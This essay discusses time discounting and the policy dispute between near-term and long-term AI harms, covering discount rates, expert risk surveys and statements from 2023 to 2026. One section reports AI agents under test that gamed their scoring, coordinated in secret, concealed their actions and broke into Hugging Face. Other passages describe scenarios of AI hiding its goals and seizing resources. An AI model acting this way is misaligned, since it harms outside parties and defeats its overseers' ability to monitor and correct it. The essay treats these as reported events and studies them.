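# Time discounting and the dispute over near-term and long-term AI harms in policy

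## What discounting is and what "near-term" and "long-term" mean in AI policy

Time discounting is the practice of giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it occurs. Governments discount when they assess whether a regulation's benefits justify its costs, and the practice now bears on a dispute about which harms from artificial intelligence (AI) policy should address first. Some people give priority to present harms, which deployed AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and lost jobs. Others give priority to possible catastrophes from more capable AI, which are called long-term risks regardless of when anyone expects them to happen.

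A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between addressing near-term and long-term harms. It could audit the software that employers use to screen job applicants, some of which may be turning away qualified people this week. Or it could spend the same money testing whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would help someone plan a mass-casualty attack. A critic of the testing may say that the danger is too far in the future, which is the only one of her possible objections that concerns discounting. She may also think that the danger is improbable, that the evidence for it is thin, that the people harmed by hiring software have a stronger claim, or that the companies warning of catastrophe don't deserve her trust.

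Some official advice on setting priorities does not consider when harms would occur. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood. Cost-benefit analysis does account for timing, because it compares a policy's costs and benefits in money after discounting those that come later.

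### Present value

Discounting gives a cost or benefit less weight the later it occurs. The discount rate is the yearly percentage used to do this, and present value is what a future cost or benefit is worth today after discounting. At a discount rate r, a harm of size H that occurs t years from now has a present value of H / (1 + r)^t, which is the compound interest formula in reverse. At 2%, a harm of 100 units thirty years from now has a present value of 100 / 1.02^30, or about 55. Someone who saves 55 units today at 2% interest will have about 100 in thirty years, enough to compensate for the damage, so by this reasoning it makes no sense to spend more than 55 now to prevent it.

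| Discount rate | Harm of 100 after 5 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91 | 55 | 14 |
| 3% | 86 | 41 | 5 |
| 7% | 71 | 13 | 0.1 |

The US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulation, told agencies in 2003 to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. OIRA's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023) announced a default rate of 2%, which the next administration revoked.

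The choice of discount rate largely determines how much a harm a century away counts today. At 2%, 100 units of such harm weigh about 120 times as much as at 7%. The rate matters much less for a harm five years away, where 100 units count as 91 at 2% and 71 at 7%. Anyone who expects an AI catastrophe within a few years can therefore accept an ordinary discount rate and still give that catastrophe most of its weight.

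### Reasons for discounting

Economists often build the rate from its parts with the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

The rule is named after Frank Ramsey. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that his 1928 paper on saving supplied the reasoning but not the formula. The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which means counting a person's welfare for less only because it comes later. Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible", and philosophers and economists still argue over whether he was right.

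The second term accounts for people being richer in the future. In it, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. If consumption grows by 2% a year and δ is zero, an η of 1 gives a discount rate of 2%, and an η of 1.5 gives 3%.

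This second reason rests on a forecast that later people will be better off, not on caring less about them. It applies most naturally to money and what it buys. A richer person is harmed less by losing a hundred dollars, but she is not necessarily harmed less by dying early. The forecast is also an average. Beard and Kaczmarek report the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that some future people may be no better off than people today, and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because their contemporaries are doing well. Workers whom automation leaves poorer would be an example.

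Another reason for discounting is the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit or suffer. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change assumed a background risk of human extinction of 0.1% a year and let that risk make up the whole of δ. Beard and Kaczmarek note that if this were the true risk today, people would be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Yet discounting at this rate only reduces a harm of 100 units a century away to about 90. Although the extinction risk takes the place of pure time preference in the formula, it is a probability, so analysts can choose the same δ either because they care less about later people or because they doubt that those people will exist.

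The only extinction risk that belongs in the discount rate is the background risk, which the decision at hand does not affect. Beard and Kaczmarek, following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, hold that analysts should count the full loss of welfare from any extinction risk that the decision does affect. If frontier testing lowers the chance that AI destroys humanity, that reduction is the benefit of the programme. If an analyst included the same danger in the discount rate, a more dangerous technology would perversely make the future count for less and prevention look less worthwhile.

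### Putting deaths and lost futures on the scale

To compare either programme with its cost, an analyst needs a monetary value for preventing one expected death. This is called the value of a statistical life, and in the United States it is about $10 million. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This figure is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

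Agencies differ on the money value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because the department adjusts the figure for prices and real incomes. The part of the increase that comes from real income growth offsets some of the discounting, since the same growth also raises the discount rate. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules in January 2026, on the ground that the figures implied more certainty than was warranted.

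As a rough example, suppose frontier testing would remove a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, or $100 billion valuing each life at $10 million. At a 3% discount rate, the present value is about $86 billion if the attack would come in five years and about $41 billion if it would come in thirty. The extra twenty-five years cut the value by about half, while lowering the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.01% would cut it to a hundredth.

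Published probabilities of AI catastrophe differ widely, partly because definitions of "catastrophe" vary. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if no one takes further precautions. Forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same horizon, but they used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. The expert panel's definition required one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions. Even these thresholds are uneven, since a million deaths valued at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and they describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief. The percentages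 are weak evidence of how often such outcomes will occur, but they show how much a ranking of harms can change before any discount rate is applied.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes existential disasters from other catastrophes by whether civilisation could recover, as it might after a catastrophe that affected a tenth of the world's population. Under these definitions, a lasting dictatorship would count as an existential disaster even if everyone survived, although *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the public argument about AI deals mostly with extinction.

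Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. The publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) contrasts it with ordinary long-range planning, which looks decades or perhaps a century ahead. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gives a stronger version, that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. The discount rate is decisive for longtermism. At a constant 2%, a harm of 100 units five centuries away has a present value of 0.005, so a longtermist has to reject any such rate for welfare. Probability also matters. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about that risk may make other causes, such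 as poverty and global health, more attractive.

A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, the loss from extinction includes the deaths of everyone alive at the time, but not the absence of people who would otherwise have been born later. Someone who rejects longtermism can therefore consistently want frontier models tested first, if she thinks the danger is likely enough and near enough to harm people alive today.

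### What the labels mix together

Discounting is harder to apply in AI policy because "near-term" and "long-term" refer to more than timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers used the two terms and found that they combined four distinctions: whether a harm comes soon or late, whether it is well understood or speculative, how large it is, and whether it requires AI much more advanced than today's. Each distinction is a matter of degree, but the labels suggest two separate groups of harms. They imply that near-term harms are imminent, certain, of any size and caused by existing systems, while long-term harms are distant, speculative, vast and caused by systems nobody has built.

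Some writers have used one criterion to define "near-term" and another to define "long-term". A 2017 careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by the capability of the AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) contrasted "immediate or imminent" challenges with longer-term concerns that are "less certain". They also argued that the two sets of issues have many connections.

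AI systems already in use can cause harm that appears only years later. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. Hiring software is a likely example, because a group it shuts out of entry-level jobs will earn and save less for decades. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, make a similar point about African states, where they see dependence on foreign technology "building up now" with consequences still to come. A high discount rate gives less weight to these later losses too, so it does not automatically favour people who campaign against present harms.

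More advanced AI, by contrast, may arrive soon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it plausible that a system will match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks before 2030. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposes dropping the term "long-term" because estimates of when advanced AI would arrive had often shrunk from decades in 2020 to single-digit years by the time he wrote. Häggström mostly sympathizes with AI safety, the field concerned with catastrophe, but his objection to the term holds even if those estimates are too short, because a label for a kind of harm should not presuppose when the harm will occur. The term is still used, however. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news coverage, gives as its example of a long-term risk an article that described human-level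 general AI as only a small step away.

A distant harm is not necessarily speculative. The carbon that data centres emit today will warm the climate for generations, through a well-understood mechanism. Near-term harms can also be very uncertain. Current models could help attackers this decade, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%, with a confidence interval from 15% to 27.5%. Even bias in a particular hiring tool may be a guess until somebody audits it. People who dismiss AI catastrophe do not always combine the objection that it is speculative with the objection that it is distant. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists "speculation" and "distant timeline" as separate grounds, each used by two speakers.

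Familiar harms can be enormous. The same expert panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of reaching the catastrophic threshold by 2030, even if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The arithmetic above showed that this threshold is generous, but job losses on that scale would still be more than a modest near-term problem.

Confusing these distinctions has led people to argue past one another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025),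 in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe a related habit among researchers, many of whom define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems and so treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. They argue that each effort to reduce harm should be judged on its merits. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, also call for separating the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk.

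Some of the disagreement would remain after this sorting, because it is about who should be helped first. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe someone who believes that society should put its worst-off members first. She is likely to work on fairness and social justice however certain or large she thinks other dangers are, and a lower discount rate would give her no reason to move the regulator's money from the hiring audit to the frontier tests.

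## Published positions from 2023 to 2026 on which AI harms come first

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people have signed, brought the argument over which AI harms should come first to a wide public. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

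"Pause Giant AI Experiments" addresses both immediate and distant dangers. It questions whether people should automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace them, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood their information channels with propaganda. It also calls for legal liability for harm caused by AI, independent audits, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. These measures would affect systems already in use, whereas the pause would leave GPT-4 and weaker systems on the market.

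The first work the institute cited was a 2021 paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors replied within days through DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they accused the institute that had cited them of spreading fear about imaginary digital minds and of following "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores the harm deployed systems do. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers, the mass theft of data, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and to hold them responsible for their products' output.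 They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants at automated borders and the workers who filter disturbing material out of chatbots' answers.

DAIR overstated its charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the letter has passages on propaganda and liability. The two lists of demands overlap a good deal. The groups disagreed about whether much more powerful AI was a real prospect and about who should decide what gets built. Neither group discussed how much less a later harm should count. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues thought the catastrophe was a fantasy, and they never claimed that one in 2040 would matter less than one in 2023.

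Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement gives no date and does not compare extinction with bias or lost jobs. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in the release that governments should confront the risk of extinction while also grappling with immediate risks such as misinformation, but the release gives no guidance on which to choose if a regulator can fund only one programme.

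### AlgorithmWatch's case for accountability

By 2025 some critics had moved away from calling long-term risks imaginary. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. They say they take risks on every time scale seriously, including those from highly capable models, but they reject a policy debate built around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities.

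Loi and colleagues object that people who expect AGI treat its arrival as a fact to plan around, when societies could choose to promote or avoid it. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who declared early in 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who estimated that the useful mental work AI models can do was growing more than twentyfold a year, and that business could go on as usual only if the trends behind that growth stopped. Loi and colleagues argue that once people accept such a forecast, they ask how to make superintelligence safe and stop asking which systems they want and who should build them.

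Loi and colleagues also object to how longtermists calculate risk. The chance that a coin lands heads comes from repeated trials, whereas a survey on human-level AI by 2030 collects personal judgements about something that has never happened. Longtermists then multiply these judgements by the enormous number of people who may live later, so that even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any violation of rights today. Loi and colleagues still agree with longtermists that future people matter.

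They think longtermists neglect a chain of causes in which human rights violations could erode democracy, a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate, and a society that cannot coordinate could not deal with an existential threat. If they are right, protecting rights now would also reduce the risk of catastrophe later. They concede that empirical research is needed to show how far longtermists undervalue such chains. In the meantime, they propose assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights and investigating particular uses. In their work on elections in Germany and Switzerland, they found that the safeguards on language models did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates.

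The criticism of longtermist arithmetic is weaker against someone who fears extinction soon. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years amounts to 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues' doubts about the 10% would still apply.

### Proposals to handle both together

Loi and colleagues accept that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think dialogue is impossible as long as longtermists use a method that makes extinction override everything else. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter in October 2023 that asked for three American policies to address current and future harms at once.

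Researchers who study the two kinds of harm seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, after a language model had removed irrelevant ones. Only 9.5% of the papers contained both kinds of keywords. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists across their work, so the camps may be less closed than the other figures suggest.

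Roytburg and Miller argue that ethics and safety researchers need each other, because a system that treats people unjustly is not safe, and no system will stay just if nobody can control it. They point out that the two fields work on some of the same technical problems under different names. Ethics researchers ask for transparency and safety researchers for interpretability, and both want to know why a model produced a given output. Shared tools would let some spending serve both aims, but they would not help a regulator choose between the hiring audit and the test of whether a model would help with a mass-casualty attack, which need different staff and data.

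Garrison Lovely offers a political version of the same idea in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin. Lovely treats both extreme disruption of the labour market and dangers to security as existential risks, and proposes to address them by taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. Mass unemployment would be existential in the strict sense only if humanity never recovered from it. But the proposal doesn't depend on calling it existential, because a less powerful industry might be easier to restrain from causing either harm.

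### The exchange of autumn 2026

People who prioritize preventing catastrophe have made stronger demands since the pause letter. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in almost every field, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the pause, the proposed ban has no set end date. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

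On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years working on the early training of models there and at OpenAI. In his post, which Solnit (2026) quotes at length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is some evidence that he was sincere, but very little evidence that his forecast is right.

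Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes his reply, which put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that Hinton, when asked about Hubinger's figure, called it "not unreasonable" but also said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

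In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari says that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the frontier AI labs, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that the debate is largely beside the point. He accepts that people should worry about rogue agents and superintelligence, but he holds that flawed AI is already doing immense harm because institutions push it into everything. His main example is a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to describe the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's description falsely included components for a nuclear weapons programme, and aircraft had taken off for an armed boarding before officials found the mistake. Marcetic notes that a war between the United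 States and China could turn nuclear and threaten the species, which makes his example of present harm also a near miss with catastrophe.

The Nation makes a related point about Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army reportedly used to list people to kill in Gaza. The danger came from software that did what its users wanted, so better alignment in Hubinger's sense would not have protected the victims. This is a stronger reason for a separate policy on military AI than the fact that the deaths have already happened.

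The science writer Philip Ball was more concerned with who gets believed. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith but complains that no journalist asked how Hubinger arrived at his number. He would rather see urgent laws against fraud, sexual images of children, copyright breaches and deepfakes that subvert elections. He extended the argument in October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he says the real objection is to how the debate is framed, more than to any probability. In his view, the industry has persuaded people that its engineers know best and that technical progress is as unstoppable as a law of nature. Loi and colleagues had made the same complaint about inevitability a year earlier.

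Others dispute the mechanism by which AI is supposed to kill everyone. Coxon's warning follows a line of thought from Nick Bostrom, in which an AI acquires a goal its makers never intended, hides it, and gathers resources until nobody can stop it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says that researchers who speak of a model's goals are describing regular patterns in its output, and that a pattern cannot cause new goals such as self-preservation. In his title, he also makes the familiar charge that such warnings help the companies.

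Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises this reasoning, arguing that much of the left treats the fact that models predict the next word as settling what they will be able to do. Seymour's argument still leaves open the possibility that a program could break into a computer without the kind of goals he says AI lacks. Ordinary malware already does this, and its victims are no better off because it lacks such goals.

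The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts superintelligence for another reason. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will eventually surpass humans. He thinks his case needs no further philosophy, but it does rely on a forecast that the improvement will continue. If Pinker is right about experiments, the need for them would slow such a system's progress in fields like biology but wouldn't keep it below human level.

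The Breakthrough Journal published an essay by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom. They want policy to address catastrophic risks and stop using extinction as the standard. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The writers also think fear of AI acting by itself has drawn attention away from what governments and criminals could do with it. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* takes a similar view, warning of crises that could kill people but would not destroy civilisation.

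This middle position fits neither "near-term" nor "long-term". Someone who holds it regards Hubinger's 10% as a guess but would probably still fund the test of whether an AI model helps with a mass-casualty attack, since an attack that kills a million people is exactly what the Breakthrough Journal's writers have in mind.

### Forecasts and their dates

Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement of 2023 included a date for the catastrophe. By September 2026, many of the people issuing warnings were naming years or even months. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September raising the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within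 six to twelve months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Common Dreams reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, announced that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would have great consequences. It also reports that Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act.

These dates refer to different events. Hinton's year is a deadline for legislators, and someone can believe that a law must pass by 2027 to prevent a disaster in 2035. Amodei was describing damage to the internet, which most people would survive. Only Coxon and Hubinger gave a timeframe for extinction. For all of them, the "long-term" risk still falls within the working lives of today's officials, and before much of the income loss that a biased hiring tool causes.

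Many forecasters expect advanced AI later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and runs forecasting tournaments, defined AGI strictly, as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

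The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to Coxon's timeline. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes his opinion that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, although Marcus finds the account of the laboratories plausible and disturbing. Most of the other replies don't depend on the timeline and would still apply if Coxon had written 2060 instead of 2030.

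Estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe differ even more than the dates. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' predictions, is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Harford reports its results, which appear here beside Hubinger's estimate.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
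| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a tenth of the world's population | By 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a tenth of the world's population | By 2050 | Under 5% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | Catastrophe from any cause | By 2050 | 8.5% |

Anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth of the population, so the AI forecasters' probability of extinction by 2050 must be below 5%, less than half of what Hubinger expects in a much shorter time. Discounting would do little to close this gap, because even a 7% rate removes only about half the weight of a harm ten years away, while lowering the probability from 10% to 0.5% removes 95%.

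It is hard to say who is closer to the truth. Tetlock usually defines an event precisely, sets a deadline and waits, but Harford observes that this isn't satisfactory when the event is everyone's death. The project also forecasts smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives. People can observe these and may learn something from them about larger ones, though a good record on smaller disasters would still be uncertain evidence about an event without precedent.

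In the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and now reissued, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously. They hold governments to the same standard, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. Narayanan does not object to forecasting in general and advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. He and Kapoor also concede the main difficulty with their position, which is that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

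Homeland Security Newswire describes how experts dealt with a similar fear in 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. They could calculate this because they had a good theory of the reactions involved. No comparable theory yet exists for what a superintelligent system would do, so nobody can derive either Hubinger's 10% or a figure near zero from theory.

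### The break-in at Hugging Face

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to an incident two months earlier, in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

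The Breakthrough Journal attributes the behaviour to the agents' training, which rewarded them when they cheated without being caught and so reinforced both the cheating and the concealment. OpenAI then gave these agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. On this account, the agents applied habits they had learned and had no will of their own.

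People who fear catastrophe see an early form of it here. The agents disobeyed instructions, coordinated in secret, hid what they were doing and attacked a system outside the test, all of which figure in the scenario derived from Bostrom. The journalist Chris Hedges draws the usual inference in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, warning that people may be less fortunate once such systems are more capable and can improve themselves. He also says that the swarm developed its own goals, which goes beyond METR's finding. An agent that breaks into a company to get a better score on a test is still pursuing the score, though in a way no one wanted.

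The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards the episode as a security failure. As Ball reports, she points out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball adds that describing agents as having "gone rogue" takes responsibility away from the company that ran the test.

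Mitchell explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them used the opening to attack another company. The Breakthrough Journal's account of rewards is more useful for that. Being able to switch the agents off is also of little use to operators who don't know they need to. OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

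The incident is much weaker evidence for extinction. The Breakthrough Journal's writers stress that every prominent case of this kind has involved models in training or under test, in conditions meant to push them to their limits. They know of no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. Getting from the break-in to Hubinger's estimate requires assuming that far more capable agents will behave the same way and that developers will keep failing to contain them. METR's findings make the first assumption easier to believe than it was in 2023, and the week's delay does the same for the second, but neither is enough to calculate a probability.

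The near-term and long-term labels also fit the break-in badly. It has already happened, so it can't be a long-term risk in the calendar sense, and it came from agents under test, so it isn't among the present harms that deployed products cause. A regulator who accepted Mitchell's reading would require sealed test environments and constant monitoring of what agents do in them. One who accepted Coxon's would want the same measures, but would also have to decide whether any level of containment is good enough for the next model.

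## Philosophical arguments on whether later harms should count for less

Hardly anyone in the public argument about AI claims that a death in 2040 matters less than a death this year. Economists make such a claim whenever they use a discount rate with a positive pure time preference, and philosophers have objected to it for more than a century. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He made an exception only for the greater uncertainty about how people's acts will affect later generations and whether those generations will exist. He also limited the claim to "a universal point of view", and defenders of discounting have since asked whether a government has to adopt it.

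Ramsey set pure time preference at zero in the main part of his 1928 paper and blamed discounting on "weakness of the imagination", though he later worked out what follows if people do discount. The economist Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, recalls that Ramsey spoke differently to friends in Cambridge. He told them that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as in space, and that its eventual cooling had a present value of almost nothing. The two remarks are compatible if Ramsey was telling his friends how much he cared about the distant future and arguing in the paper about how much weight a society should give it.

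William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the main models of climate policy, has dismissed the case for a zero rate of pure time preference as a product of British utilitarianism. But Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for discounting well-being by its date. The philosopher Simon Caney, another non-utilitarian, argues that being born later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, describe such discounting as discrimination by date of birth. At a pure time preference of 2%, a life that begins in 35 years counts half as much as an identical life that begins today.

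The best-known illustration comes from Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit's "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), in which a young person learns that she must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted another helping of dessert. At a pure time preference of only 1% a year, Cleopatra would have counted a death today as about one seven-hundred-millionth of a death in her own time, so the dessert might well have passed a cost-benefit test.

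### Replacing "later" with the real reason

Cowen and Parfit suspected that most people who discount later harms have in mind some reason other than the delay itself, one that often accompanies delay. They proposed naming that reason, applying it directly, and asking whether it grows by the same percentage every year. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* had introduced the problem with harms such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation.

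The most common reason for giving later harms less weight is uncertainty, since forecasts about distant events are more often wrong. Cowen and Parfit agree that an unlikely harm should count for less, but they want analysts to discount it for being unlikely rather than for being later. Probability doesn't fall at a steady yearly rate. If engineers expect a container of nuclear waste to hold for three centuries and then corrode, the chance of a leak rises with time. Many people who worry about AI likewise expect the yearly risk to grow as models become more capable, so a discount rate that shrinks the harm every year would misstate their view.

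*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a limited role for probability in the discount rate. Any model leaves out events that could overturn its predictions, and the paper uses a small discount on future welfare to allow for them. Its rates tend to be lower than those economists infer from people's behaviour. The proposal is reasonable for dangers that the analyst can't list, but applying the same discount to a danger she has already estimated would count the doubt twice.

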